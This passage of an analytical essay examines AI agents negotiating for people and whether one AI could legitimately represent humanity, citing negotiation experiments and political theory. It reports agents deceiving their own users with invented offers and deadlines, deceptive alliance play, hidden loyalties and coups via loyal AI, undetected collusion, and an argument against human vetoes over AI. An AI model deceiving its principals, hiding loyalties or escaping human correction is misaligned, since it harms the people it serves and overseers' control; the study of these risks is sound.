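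The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from one company trading household goods, and they could inspect what they had bought. A nation would find it much harder to notice a bad deal if its representative had negotiated over technology the nation did not understand.

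### Whether the stronger agent always wins

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared agents with each other and with a theoretical ideal, an equilibrium in which each side makes its best offer given what it has inferred from the other's behaviour. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If waiting makes a deal less valuable, this delay destroys 21 to 34 per cent of the surplus the two sides could have had.

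The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. Mid-tier models did so in 0.6 per cent, and the most capable models never did. Capability predicted much less reliably which side got the larger share. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model was the worst seller against other companies' best models, keeping only 27 per cent of the surplus.

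These results suggest that a superintelligent representative six months behind its rivals would probably not sign a loss-making contract by accident, because the best models of 2026 had already stopped making that kind of error. It might still get a small share of the surplus because of an unnoticed habit from training. But no experiment with current agents can show how superintelligences would bargain. The agents in these markets could not read each other's code, and neither side could punish the other for refusing a deal.

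### What principals bring to the bargain

Two groups with the same AI system could get different results because they instruct it differently. Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota (*Agentic Interactions*, 2026). The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 of surplus. Everyone had the same goal, because a larger share of the surplus meant a larger bonus, and people could test their instructions before submitting them.

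Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The participants' characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation, even though the agents knew nothing about the people who had instructed them. Gender and personality were among the traits that predicted results. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". They found that better models made little difference.

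Results from Anthropic's market suggest the opposite. People who asked for aggressive bargaining there did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, but the choice of model affected their results. The two studies may differ because Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole strategies, whereas Anthropic's employees gave short interviews that Claude turned into instructions.

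A single line of the mandate can also matter a great deal. Liang and Xu told their agents how costly delay was, and these figures accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. A principal can tell its agent to be more patient than the principal is. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents with generous budgets obtained smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. A poor nation with a careful mandate might therefore do better than a rich one that told its representative how much it could concede.

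Principals can also keep giving instructions during the talks. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with another AI model playing the user. An agent's side earned 13.7 per cent more on average when the user took part than when the agent worked from a written description of the user's preferences. The gain disappeared if the user only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you".

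However, in 14.3 per cent of games the agents misled or pressured their own users. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the real offer was $48. Another invented a two-minute deadline. The users could not check these claims because they could not see what the agents said to each other. This behaviour did not bring higher payouts, and it continued when the user was passive.

In a different setting, people's own decisions limited the benefit of AI help. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth different amounts to different players, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played one game with an adviser that proposed moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and one with an autonomous agent that could act alone. All three used the same AI model, and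 using them was optional. The adviser was the favourite of 44 per cent of participants and the autonomous agent of 19 per cent, but only access to the autonomous agent significantly increased the group's total gains. With the other two, players often changed or ignored good suggestions.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if supervision helps a side claim more of the surplus but does little to enlarge it. Pan and colleagues found the largest gains in zero-sum games, and no significant effect in two games where players had to find trades that benefited both sides. The chip game also rewarded players for finding such trades.

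*Choose Your Agent* also offers some hope to groups without a representative. Players who did not use the autonomous agent gained 21.6 per cent more surplus when others in their group used it, because the agents proposed better trades for everyone. But nobody in this game could lose chips without agreeing to a trade. The island state has no such protection, because the outsider and the larger countries can agree to mine its seabed without its consent.

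### Alliances and shared plans

A game of conquest is closer to a bargain in which others can take what a player has. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for four players, each with a secret goal of controlling two of the map's four regions. Players could attack one another and make private, non-binding agreements. The experiment covered six models and more than 1,100 games, including 82 in which one person played against three AI agents. The agents played for themselves, so the game tests alliances more than representation.

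Agents normally won 22.2 per cent of games, but those barred from negotiating won only 12.3 per cent. Agents told to deal with just one other player won 16.7 per cent, which suggests that any country depending on a single ally or supplier could also be at a disadvantage.

The agents' private reasoning showed that they sent deceptive messages in 20.2 per cent of negotiations. Telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, deceived others in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations but kept 77.7 per cent of its agreements, compared with 70.2 per cent for all agents. Lying would be harder if representatives could make binding promises or read each other's code. Otherwise, each group would have a reason to want a representative that lies well, and the groups would find it harder to form a bloc.

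Honest agents may also fail to carry out a plan together. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) gave pairs of agents a shared stock of resources for their own projects. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing for that round. The experiment used three models and 720 games of four rounds each. Each model could find the best joint plan when working alone with all the facts, but pairs often missed it. They stuck to early proposals, lost track of what they had promised, split resources equally when an unequal plan would have earned more, or lacked a shared history to build on.

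A weaker partner could leave its ally worse off. When the agents' goals conflicted moderately, two copies of GPT-5 Mini achieved 85.6 per cent of the best possible joint result, while GPT-5 Mini paired with Qwen 3.5 Flash achieved 77.4 per cent. Strong groups may therefore have a selfish reason to help weaker allies get better representatives, though they could also respond by leaving those allies out.

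When the goals conflicted more sharply, pairs of different models often did better than pairs of copies. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 79.8 per cent together, compared with 68.2 and 63.7 per cent when each worked with a copy of itself. This is some evidence that systems from separate developers will not always find it harder to cooperate.

### Renting a representative

Weaker groups could rent a strong representative, much as people hire lawyers. If it ran on a provider's servers, they would also avoid the cost of running the system themselves. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals, a basic service for everyone and a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Credentials might protect a shopper from a much stronger seller, but they would not protect a human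 group that needed something only an outside superintelligence controlled, because the group would have to bargain with it anyway.

A rented representative may also serve interests other than its client's. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may serve alongside its user's. For example, suppose a small country would have 5 units without a deal. One available agreement would give the country 10 units and its representative's provider nothing, while another would give the country 7 and the provider 6. The representative could report that 7 was the best offer available. The country would accept, since 7 is better than 5, and might never learn that it could have had 10.

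A provider with no stake in the deal could still cause trouble by serving both sides. It would know what each was willing to concede, and its system might have a built-in bias towards one side, like the Qwen models that gave 70 per cent of the surplus to the buyer. The provider's own government could also order it to favour national interests or withdraw the service during a dispute. Sharp and colleagues point out that customers who use a model through its provider have limited control over updates and depend on the provider for continued access.

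A country renting its representative from a foreign company would need a substitute for the oversight that restrains human lawyers. It could ask a rival provider's system to check each proposed agreement, which would work best if the two companies answered to different governments. It could also test the representative before hiring it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests an agent by having it bargain with the agent of an insurer, a landlord or another party. The tested agent's mandate includes a limit it must never go below and, in some cases, a fact it must not reveal. Such tests could catch careless agents, but a superintelligent system with hidden loyalties might behave well until the real bargain began, as DeepCent-2 seems to do in *AI 2027*.

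If the country ran an open-weight model, the provider could not change the system or switch it off. But the country would need its own computers and engineers, and would probably have to accept a model several months behind the best. It would still have to trust whoever trained the model.

### Pooling resources

Several weak groups could instead share the cost of one strong representative. This could be worthwhile even for groups that would normally do better bargaining separately. In the earlier example of two complementary groups, separate representatives won a total of 0.8 and a joint bargainer won 0.5, but all of them were as skilled as the outsider. If the separate representatives were weaker and won only a quarter of what was at stake instead of half, their total would fall to 0.4. The groups would then gain by pooling their money for a joint bargainer strong enough to win half.

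They might do better still by sharing the AI system but keeping separate mandates and signatures. If it bargained for each group as well as the outsider did for itself, they could get the full 0.8. This arrangement works less well when the groups are rivals. Two countries that share a river might both want their shared representative to secure the same water, and it would know the least that each would accept. If one country had paid for most of the system, the other could reasonably suspect that it favoured the country that paid more.

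Separate copies that could not exchange information would keep each country's limits private, but would bring back the danger of deals that left both worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model the design of such agents as a game, find the same danger, and propose mediators to change the incentives. The two countries would then have to trust the mediator not to favour either.

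Pooling also does little for people whose representative acts for their government rather than for them. Ten governments that shared a representative could use it to make deals that enriched all ten at their populations' expense. A persecuted minority might try to rent its own representative, but it would need money, a provider willing to defy its government, and outsiders willing to recognize agreements the representative signed.

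## By what right a single representative would speak for humanity

If a single AI system represented humanity, it would sign agreements for about eight billion people, most of whom would have had no part in choosing it. A persecuted minority with no representative can at least say that it never agreed to anything, but this system would sign for that minority too. It might win people better terms than they could get separately, but that would not show that it had a right to commit them.

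### What makes somebody a representative

Most modern discussion of representation starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the several senses of the word that Pitkin separates. Three matter for bargaining. Authorisation is the process, such as an election or appointment, that gives someone the standing to act for others. Accountability is the power of those others to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or at least to get a response. Substantive representation means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

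Aligning a superintelligence with people's interests doesn't authorise it to represent them or give them a way to hold it to account. A superintelligence that nobody chose and nobody can switch off might still serve their interests very well. Authorisation doesn't guarantee alignment either, since a president can win a fair election and then sell the country's water for private gain.

People's wishes can also conflict with their interests. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their member of Parliament owed them his judgement and should not sacrifice it to their opinion. Pitkin explains that Burke thought interests were objective, existing apart from anyone's wishes. He also believed that Parliament served one nation with one interest. Humanity's representative could claim the same freedom to use its own judgement when bargaining for survival, which nearly everybody wants.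 Its claim would be weaker when it divided the surplus, because one human group's gain could then be another's loss.

In 2006, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld proposed a broader account, in which a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. On this account, a dictator's foreign minister represents her country at the United Nations because the other members treat her as its representative. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this account allows for undemocratic representation.

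When superintelligences bargain, the outsiders are the audience. They have reason to accept whichever party can deliver what they want and asks for the least in return. Suppose two AI systems claim to speak for humanity. One has the support of most governments and asks for 40 units of energy. The other serves a small group that controls most of the world's data centres, and asks for 20. The outsiders would probably deal with the second, which would make it humanity's representative in Rehfeld's sense.

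Strong parties have in the past negotiated with whichever representatives would accept their terms. In December 1835, a minority faction of the Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi. The principal chief, John Ross, and the Cherokee National Council rejected it. The United States Senate ratified it anyway, and in 1838 American soldiers forced out the Cherokee who had stayed.

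The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, points out that an audience can make someone a group's representative by relying on their word about what the group wants, even if they never sought the role. She says this is not authorisation, which requires a conscious grant of power. An outside superintelligence might ask a popular chatbot what humans would accept and treat the answer as humanity's position, without the chatbot's makers knowing.

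### The objection to a single representative

A critic of a single representative could argue as follows:

1. An agreement binds people only if they authorised whoever signed it or can hold the signer to account.
2. No procedure lets all humans do either.
3. The agreement may be irreversible, so people could not give or withhold their consent later.
4. A single representative would therefore bind billions of people without any right to do so.

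### Treaties bind people who never agreed to them

States routinely commit people who had no say in the decision. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign for a country without showing any special authority. The commitment outlasts the government that made it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 still binds Chile, although most living Chileans were born after Chile signed it.

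Treaties are a counterexample if the critic means that every person must authorise the signer. The critic could reply that Chileans today hold somebody to account, because they can replace their government and their government can leave the treaty. This reply doesn't cover people living under dictatorships, whose treaties are just as valid in law. Treaty law mostly records which signatures states accept from one another, so it is better evidence of who counts as a representative in Rehfeld's sense than of who has a moral right to sign.

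The law also limits the effect of a signature. A treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't consented to it. It is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, or if it conflicts with one of a few basic rules, such as the ban on genocide. A state can withdraw its consent if another negotiating party bribed its representative.

If a government limits what its negotiator may sign, it normally cannot escape a treaty that breaks the limit unless it told the other side about the limit beforehand. In the earlier example, a principal instructed its representative to accept no fewer than 30 units and to sign nothing that restricted human reproduction. Under a similar rule, the ban on restricting reproduction would protect people only if the outsiders knew about it. But announcing the minimum of 30 units would invite an offer of exactly 30. Humanity could therefore publish the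 subjects on which its representative has no authority to sign and keep secret the minimum it would accept.

The rule against threats is harder to apply to bargaining among superintelligences. Almost any agreement with an outside superintelligence that could leave humans with nothing might look coerced. If coercion voided every such agreement, humans would be free to break their promises, and outsiders would have little reason to offer anything in return for them.

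### Whether everyone could choose it or dismiss it

Practical obstacles do not rule out a worldwide vote. About 642 million people voted in India's general election of 2024, and the world has close to six billion adults. The main obstacle is political, since many governments would not let their citizens vote freely. Holding elections is also not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on regimes that avoid massive fraud but harass the opposition and deny it fair media coverage.

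Having citizens chosen by lottery authorise the representative would avoid some of these problems. British Columbia asked a Citizens' Assembly of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, to design a new electoral system, and put its proposal to a referendum in 2005. The proposal won 57.7 per cent of the vote but needed 60. A global assembly could draft a mandate in the same way, but a government might still intimidate the members who lived under it, and somebody would have to decide whether the draft took effect without a worldwide vote.

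Accountability doesn't always require elections. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways of restraining powerful international actors, and each would work on a single representative only under certain conditions:

| Kind of accountability | Example today | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A superior dismisses an official | People can still restrict or replace the system |
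| Supervisory | States supervise the World Bank | The supervisors can understand what it has done |
| Fiscal | A funder withholds money | It still depends on resources that people control |
| Legal | A court punishes officials for abuses | A court can enforce its judgments against the system |
| Market | Customers and investors go elsewhere | People have another representative to turn to |
| Peer | One charity checks another's information | Another system of similar ability examines its work |
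| Reputational | An organisation fears public disgrace | It needs people's future cooperation |

Market accountability disappears if people have only one representative, and so does peer accountability unless they keep other systems to check it. The other kinds of accountability require people to keep some power that the representative cannot remove. For example, a representative that moved its operations to an outsider's computers would no longer depend on people for funding.

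The political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks theorists have relied too much on the threat of punishing representatives. Voters may do better to choose a representative who already wants what they want, and spend less effort monitoring that person afterwards. Her "selection model" resembles AI alignment, because developers would try to build a system with the right aims before it entered the talks. The AI representative would then owe people an explanation of its actions, ideally in a conversation where both sides could ask questions.

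An AI system could explain itself far better than any politician, since it could talk with billions of people individually. But a good explanation can mislead, and people may be unable to check it, like the users in Pan, Lyu and colleagues' experiment whose own agents misled them. Mansbridge keeps some sanctions in her model because selection can go wrong, and humanity would likewise need a way to remove a badly chosen representative.

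### Agreements that nobody can undo

Most treaties let members leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, allows withdrawal with three months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. An agreement that superintelligences enforced through a system of their own, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, might not allow withdrawal at all. People who discovered years later that they had given up something valuable would have no representative they could vote out.

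Refusing an agreement can also be irreversible. Outsiders might settle terms without humanity, or destroy it. A critic who demands full consent before anyone signs has to explain why waiting is safer when people could die from the delay.

A government facing such a deadline might claim emergency authority. Rome appointed dictators in a crisis, normally for no more than six months. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It never lets them suspend the bans on torture and slavery. Both kinds of emergency power are justified partly by the expectation that normal rule will return. Emergency authority could therefore support a truce, or an agreement that expired after ten years unless people renewed it. It gives much less support to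 a permanent division of space, unless the outsiders would accept nothing else and refusal meant disaster. The Romans also found the time limit hard to enforce, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

### Consent people would have given

Somebody might defend the representative by claiming that people would have agreed if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, nobody has the right to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have done so on Monday. Humans bargaining over asteroids or distant galaxies might be in the same position, since they have little idea what these could be worth.

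Hypothetical consent is more convincing when actual consent cannot be obtained. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would want to live and cannot answer. If the patient wakes, the surgeon has to ask. An AI representative able to talk with billions of people would usually have the means to ask them, though it might not have enough time.

A different defence of a single representative is that it would get better results. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people do better at following the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. A superintelligent representative could easily pass this test on technical matters, such as whether a treaty's verification system works. The test is less helpful when people disagree about what to seek. If one possible agreement preserves wilderness and another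 makes everyone richer, greater intelligence alone may not settle which of them humanity should prefer.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy between state consent and global democracy. They think the consent of states is not enough, partly because many governments do not represent their people, and that global democracy is out of reach for now. Under their standard, an institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives could not clearly exceed, and follow its own stated procedures and goals. Because outsiders find it hard to judge whether an institution meets these conditions, it should publish enough information for independent critics to examine it, and it should be willing to revise its aims.

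By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a single representative would not need a vote from every human. It might qualify if most democracies supported it and could withdraw their support, and if separate representatives would do much worse. It would struggle to be open, because a negotiator has to keep some secrets. The larger problem is that the standard was designed for institutions that critics can improve over time. If one agreement settled everything, critics could examine the representative only after its most important act.

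### People who want no agreement, and people not yet born

Some people would reject any bargain with superintelligences. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, refuse outside contact altogether. They drive visitors away, and India forbids anyone to approach. No procedure could obtain their authorisation for a representative without violating their wish to be left alone.

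If each such person had a veto, there would be no agreement, and everybody who wanted one would have to live at the disagreement point. Without a veto, some people could be bound by an agreement they refused. Whether the representative can exempt them depends on the subject. An agreement about trade could leave the islanders alone, with their land and waters protected. An agreement to put mirrors in orbit that dimmed the Sun would affect them whether they signed or not. Those who refuse have the strongest claim to exemption when it would burden others little, and a claim to protection from harm when exemption is impossible.

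Future people can neither authorise a representative nor dismiss one, so they can be represented only in Pitkin's third sense, by someone acting in their interest. They are also easy to exploit. Suppose an outsider offers 10 units to people alive now in return for 40 units from their descendants in a century. Every living person might vote for the deal. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 to speak up for people not yet born, but the commissioner advises public bodies and cannot block their decisions. A mandate could go further, for instance by forbidding the representative to sell what only later generations would use, but people alive now would write that mandate and could change it.

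### Ruling through the representative

Whoever builds or instructs humanity's only representative might use it to rule everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a small group could seize power with advanced AI. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to take part, but AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. Developers could give a system secret loyalties, which it might pass on to successors it helped build. A group with sole access to the best systems could also plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

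The people instructing humanity's representative could also use bargaining to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. In the earlier energy example, they could tell the representative to accept 30 units instead of 35, as long as the outsider delivered all 30 to them and helped keep them in power. The outsider would gain 5 units, and it doesn't care which humans receive the rest. To everyone else, the agreement might look like an ordinary energy treaty.

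Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to powerful systems instead of one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a related choice. A single project would end the race among Western companies, which might leave more time for safety, and it could be easier to protect from theft. It could also provoke China to race harder and attract more determined attempts at theft. Forethought found the overall effects on racing and security unclear, but expected a single project to concentrate power and tentatively opposed one for that reason.

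Forethought's argument is about who builds AI systems. One project could build separate representatives for fifty countries, and several projects could inspect one shared representative. The argument therefore supports having several independent developers more clearly than it supports letting each country sign alone.

Having many representatives also does not make capture less common. Suppose each representative independently has a 5 per cent chance of falling under the control of a small group. With ten representatives of equally large populations, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. On average, the same share of humanity ends up under a captured representative as with only one. But with a single representative, there is a 5 per cent chance that this happens to everybody at once, while with ten that outcome is extremely unlikely. This advantage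 disappears if all ten use the same model and it has a secret loyalty.

### Whether many representatives would have a better claim

A democratic government's representative would have a clearer mandate than any system claiming to act for the whole world. Voters chose the government and can replace it, and courts and newspapers watch it for them, but few would have voted with superintelligent bargaining in mind. A dictatorship's representative would have a mandate only from the people who rule. A firm's would have one from its owners and directors but not from its customers, because buying a company's software does not appoint it to negotiate the buyer's future.

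None of these representatives has a mandate from people outside its own group, yet its agreements may affect them. Even if the two groups that accepted payment for the orbital mirrors had each authorised their representative by referendum, they would have had no right to sell the third group's sunlight. The objection to a single representative therefore also applies to separate ones whenever their agreements affect people they don't represent.

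A single representative would have a weak claim to act for everyone, but would at least owe something to all of them. Separate representatives could have strong claims to act for some people while owing nothing to the rest. Mansbridge describes legislators who feel responsible for people outside their districts, who cannot vote for them. A democracy's representative might likewise protect a persecuted minority abroad, but the minority could not insist on it. Separate representation is easier to justify where a group's choices mainly affect itself, and joint representation where they affect shared things, such as the atmosphere, the Sun's light and the safety of everyone alive.

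### Who claims to speak now

Governments and firms have started making agreements about superintelligence without settling who should represent whom. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

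The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger a notification. But first, each government would have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a notification.

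Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. According to VOA, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency described Xi's position more broadly, saying the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

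On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. American voters elected their president, but Chinese citizens have no comparable vote, and the companies' executives answer to boards and shareholders. None of the announcements is presented as binding on humanity. But these parties own the strongest AI systems, so outside superintelligences looking for someone to deal with might well accept them as humanity's representatives.

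### Handing decisions to AI systems

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their minds for good reasons. The essay supports doing this only after there is strong evidence that the systems are aligned, good at philosophy and reliable in less important decisions.

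Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the charge that this would disenfranchise humans. Nearly all future sentient minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could exclude far more beings than it protected. Giving digital minds the vote might bring about the change peacefully, because they would come to outnumber humans. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Finally, the right to take part in decisions may matter only because it leads to good ones, and societies already leave decisions to elected officials and deny children the vote.

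Each reply has a weakness. Nobody knows whether digital minds will have feelings, and whoever controlled their copying could create a majority, much as a party gains under some bargaining rules by sending more bargainers. Dividing space would itself be an agreement on behalf of all humans, so somebody would need the right to make it. Voters can remove officials even if the officials disagree, and children grow up to make their own decisions, but people who handed decisions to superintelligences could permanently lose the power to take them back.

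Bentham's Bulldog recognises the danger and suggests a legal process through which humans could take power back. The process would work only if the AI systems obeyed it or humans could enforce it. The blogger answers that leaving power with humans is also risky, because people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

To prevent a small group from seizing power, the blogger suggests an international project to build the systems, or a rule that they may act only when models from several leading companies agree. Investigators would check that the models were not colluding. Yudkowsky's reply to Drexler also applies here, because systems much more intelligent than the investigators might collude without being caught.

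Bentham's Bulldog also opposes giving humans a veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But the beginner and Carlsen both want to win, whereas people disagree about what the future is for. In an essay that VOA quotes, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives people more autonomy.

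The blogger expects the most radical moral advice from AI systems to go against what people want, and counts this as a reason to let the systems decide. For example, people might prefer to leave wild animals alone, while a system might conclude that reducing the animals' suffering matters more. The system might be right, but if it then signed an agreement to remake the world's forests, it would no longer represent people in Pitkin's sense, because their objections would have made no difference to what it did.

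## What a single representative would be told to want

Even if everyone authorised one AI system to represent humanity, they would have to agree on a single mandate despite wanting different things. One group might care most about Earth and another about settling distant planets. A mandate to do whatever is best for humanity would leave the representative to decide how much each group's wishes count.

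### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, who described the joint-bargaining paradox, also proved the best-known result on this problem in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Applied to a representative, the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* has three conditions:

1. Each person ranks prospects by expected utility. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the average value the person places on those outcomes, weighted by probability.
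2. The representative also ranks prospects by expected utility.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the representative ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the representative ranks it higher. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

Everyone must also use the same probabilities. The representative then has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, the same formula that Dai uses for merging finished AI systems.

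To see why utilities add up, suppose group A wants a reef restored, group B wants a telescope, and neither cares about the other's project. The representative compares two possible coin tosses. In the first, either both groups get their projects or neither does. In the second, only one group gets its project. Each group has an even chance of getting its project under either toss, so by the Pareto principle the representative must rank the two tosses equally. If it counts having neither project as 0, the value of both projects together must equal the value of the reef alone plus the value of the telescope alone.

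Other rules can lead to choices that everyone opposes. Suppose the representative can give each of two groups 4 units of utility, or toss a coin that gives one group 10 and the other nothing. Each group expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A representative told to maximise the utility of whoever ends up worst off would choose 4 each. A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues that an AI system acting for everyone should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities to avoid such choices. Some philosophers would keep the equal result and give up the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects, because the toss is certain to leave one group with nothing.

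A comment under the post raises a different problem. Suppose one party wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants staples, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight. A joint system that left neither worse off would have to prefer a coin toss to certain paperclips or certain staples. No weighted sum can do that, because the value of a coin toss is the average of its two results and cannot be higher than both. Two human groups claiming the same holy site would face the same problem. They could toss a coin before building the representative and have it honour the result, but the weighted sum would not be what made the outcome fair.

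### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In the earlier dispute over mining the asteroids, one plan gave A 6 units and B 2, and the other gave each of them 3. With equal weights, the representative prefers the first plan by 8 to 6. If B's weight is four times A's, it prefers the second by 15 to 14. Both sets of weights satisfy all of the theorem's conditions, so the groups would have to settle the weights first, as the founders do in Dai's mergers.

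Even "equal weights" has no clear meaning until the groups' utilities are on a common scale. Multiplying one group's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it ten times the influence on the sum. The representative could score every group's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, but a group facing extinction would then count no more than one facing a mild inconvenience. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a common scale follows if people's well-being is comparable and it makes no moral difference who has which level of it. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much is known about the individuals. A superintelligence might know a great deal about them, but a group would have reason to doubt comparisons that reduced its influence.

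People may also be unsure of their own priorities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's approach to people who each have several acceptable utility functions. In its main result, the group's preferences must take account of every combination of those functions, so a representative could not pick the most convenient version of what each person wants.

### Using rankings alone

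A mandate could avoid comparing utilities by using only people's rankings of the options, as many elections do. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this creates a problem of its own. Suppose a rule has to combine the rankings of two or more people, over at least three options, into one consistent ranking, whatever those people prefer. For any finite number of people, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

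- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle. Suppose A ranks three offers X, Y, Z from best to worst, B ranks them Y, Z, X, and C ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. An outsider could exploit a representative that followed these majorities. If humanity held X, the outsider could charge a small fee to replace it with Z, another to replace Z with Y, and a third to replace Y with X. Humanity would then hold X again, having paid three fees.

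Some economists reject Arrow's condition that only preferences between the two options being compared should matter. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, joins many others in thinking that Arrow should not have imposed it on every ethical method of combining preferences. In bargaining, however, dropping the condition could help outsiders. Suppose three groups prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins. An outsider then adds an offer Z, which the three groups rank last and the other two rank between Y and X. If the representative awards 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a third, Y now beats X by 7 points to 6.

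Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two offers, which a majority vote can settle. Majority voting also gives consistent results when the options lie along a line, such as amounts of land to lease, and each group likes an option less the further it is from the group's favourite. The theorem also doesn't rule out Harsanyi's weighted sum, which uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. But knowing the strength of preferences helps only if the representative can compare it between people, which again requires a common scale.

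### When groups disagree about the future

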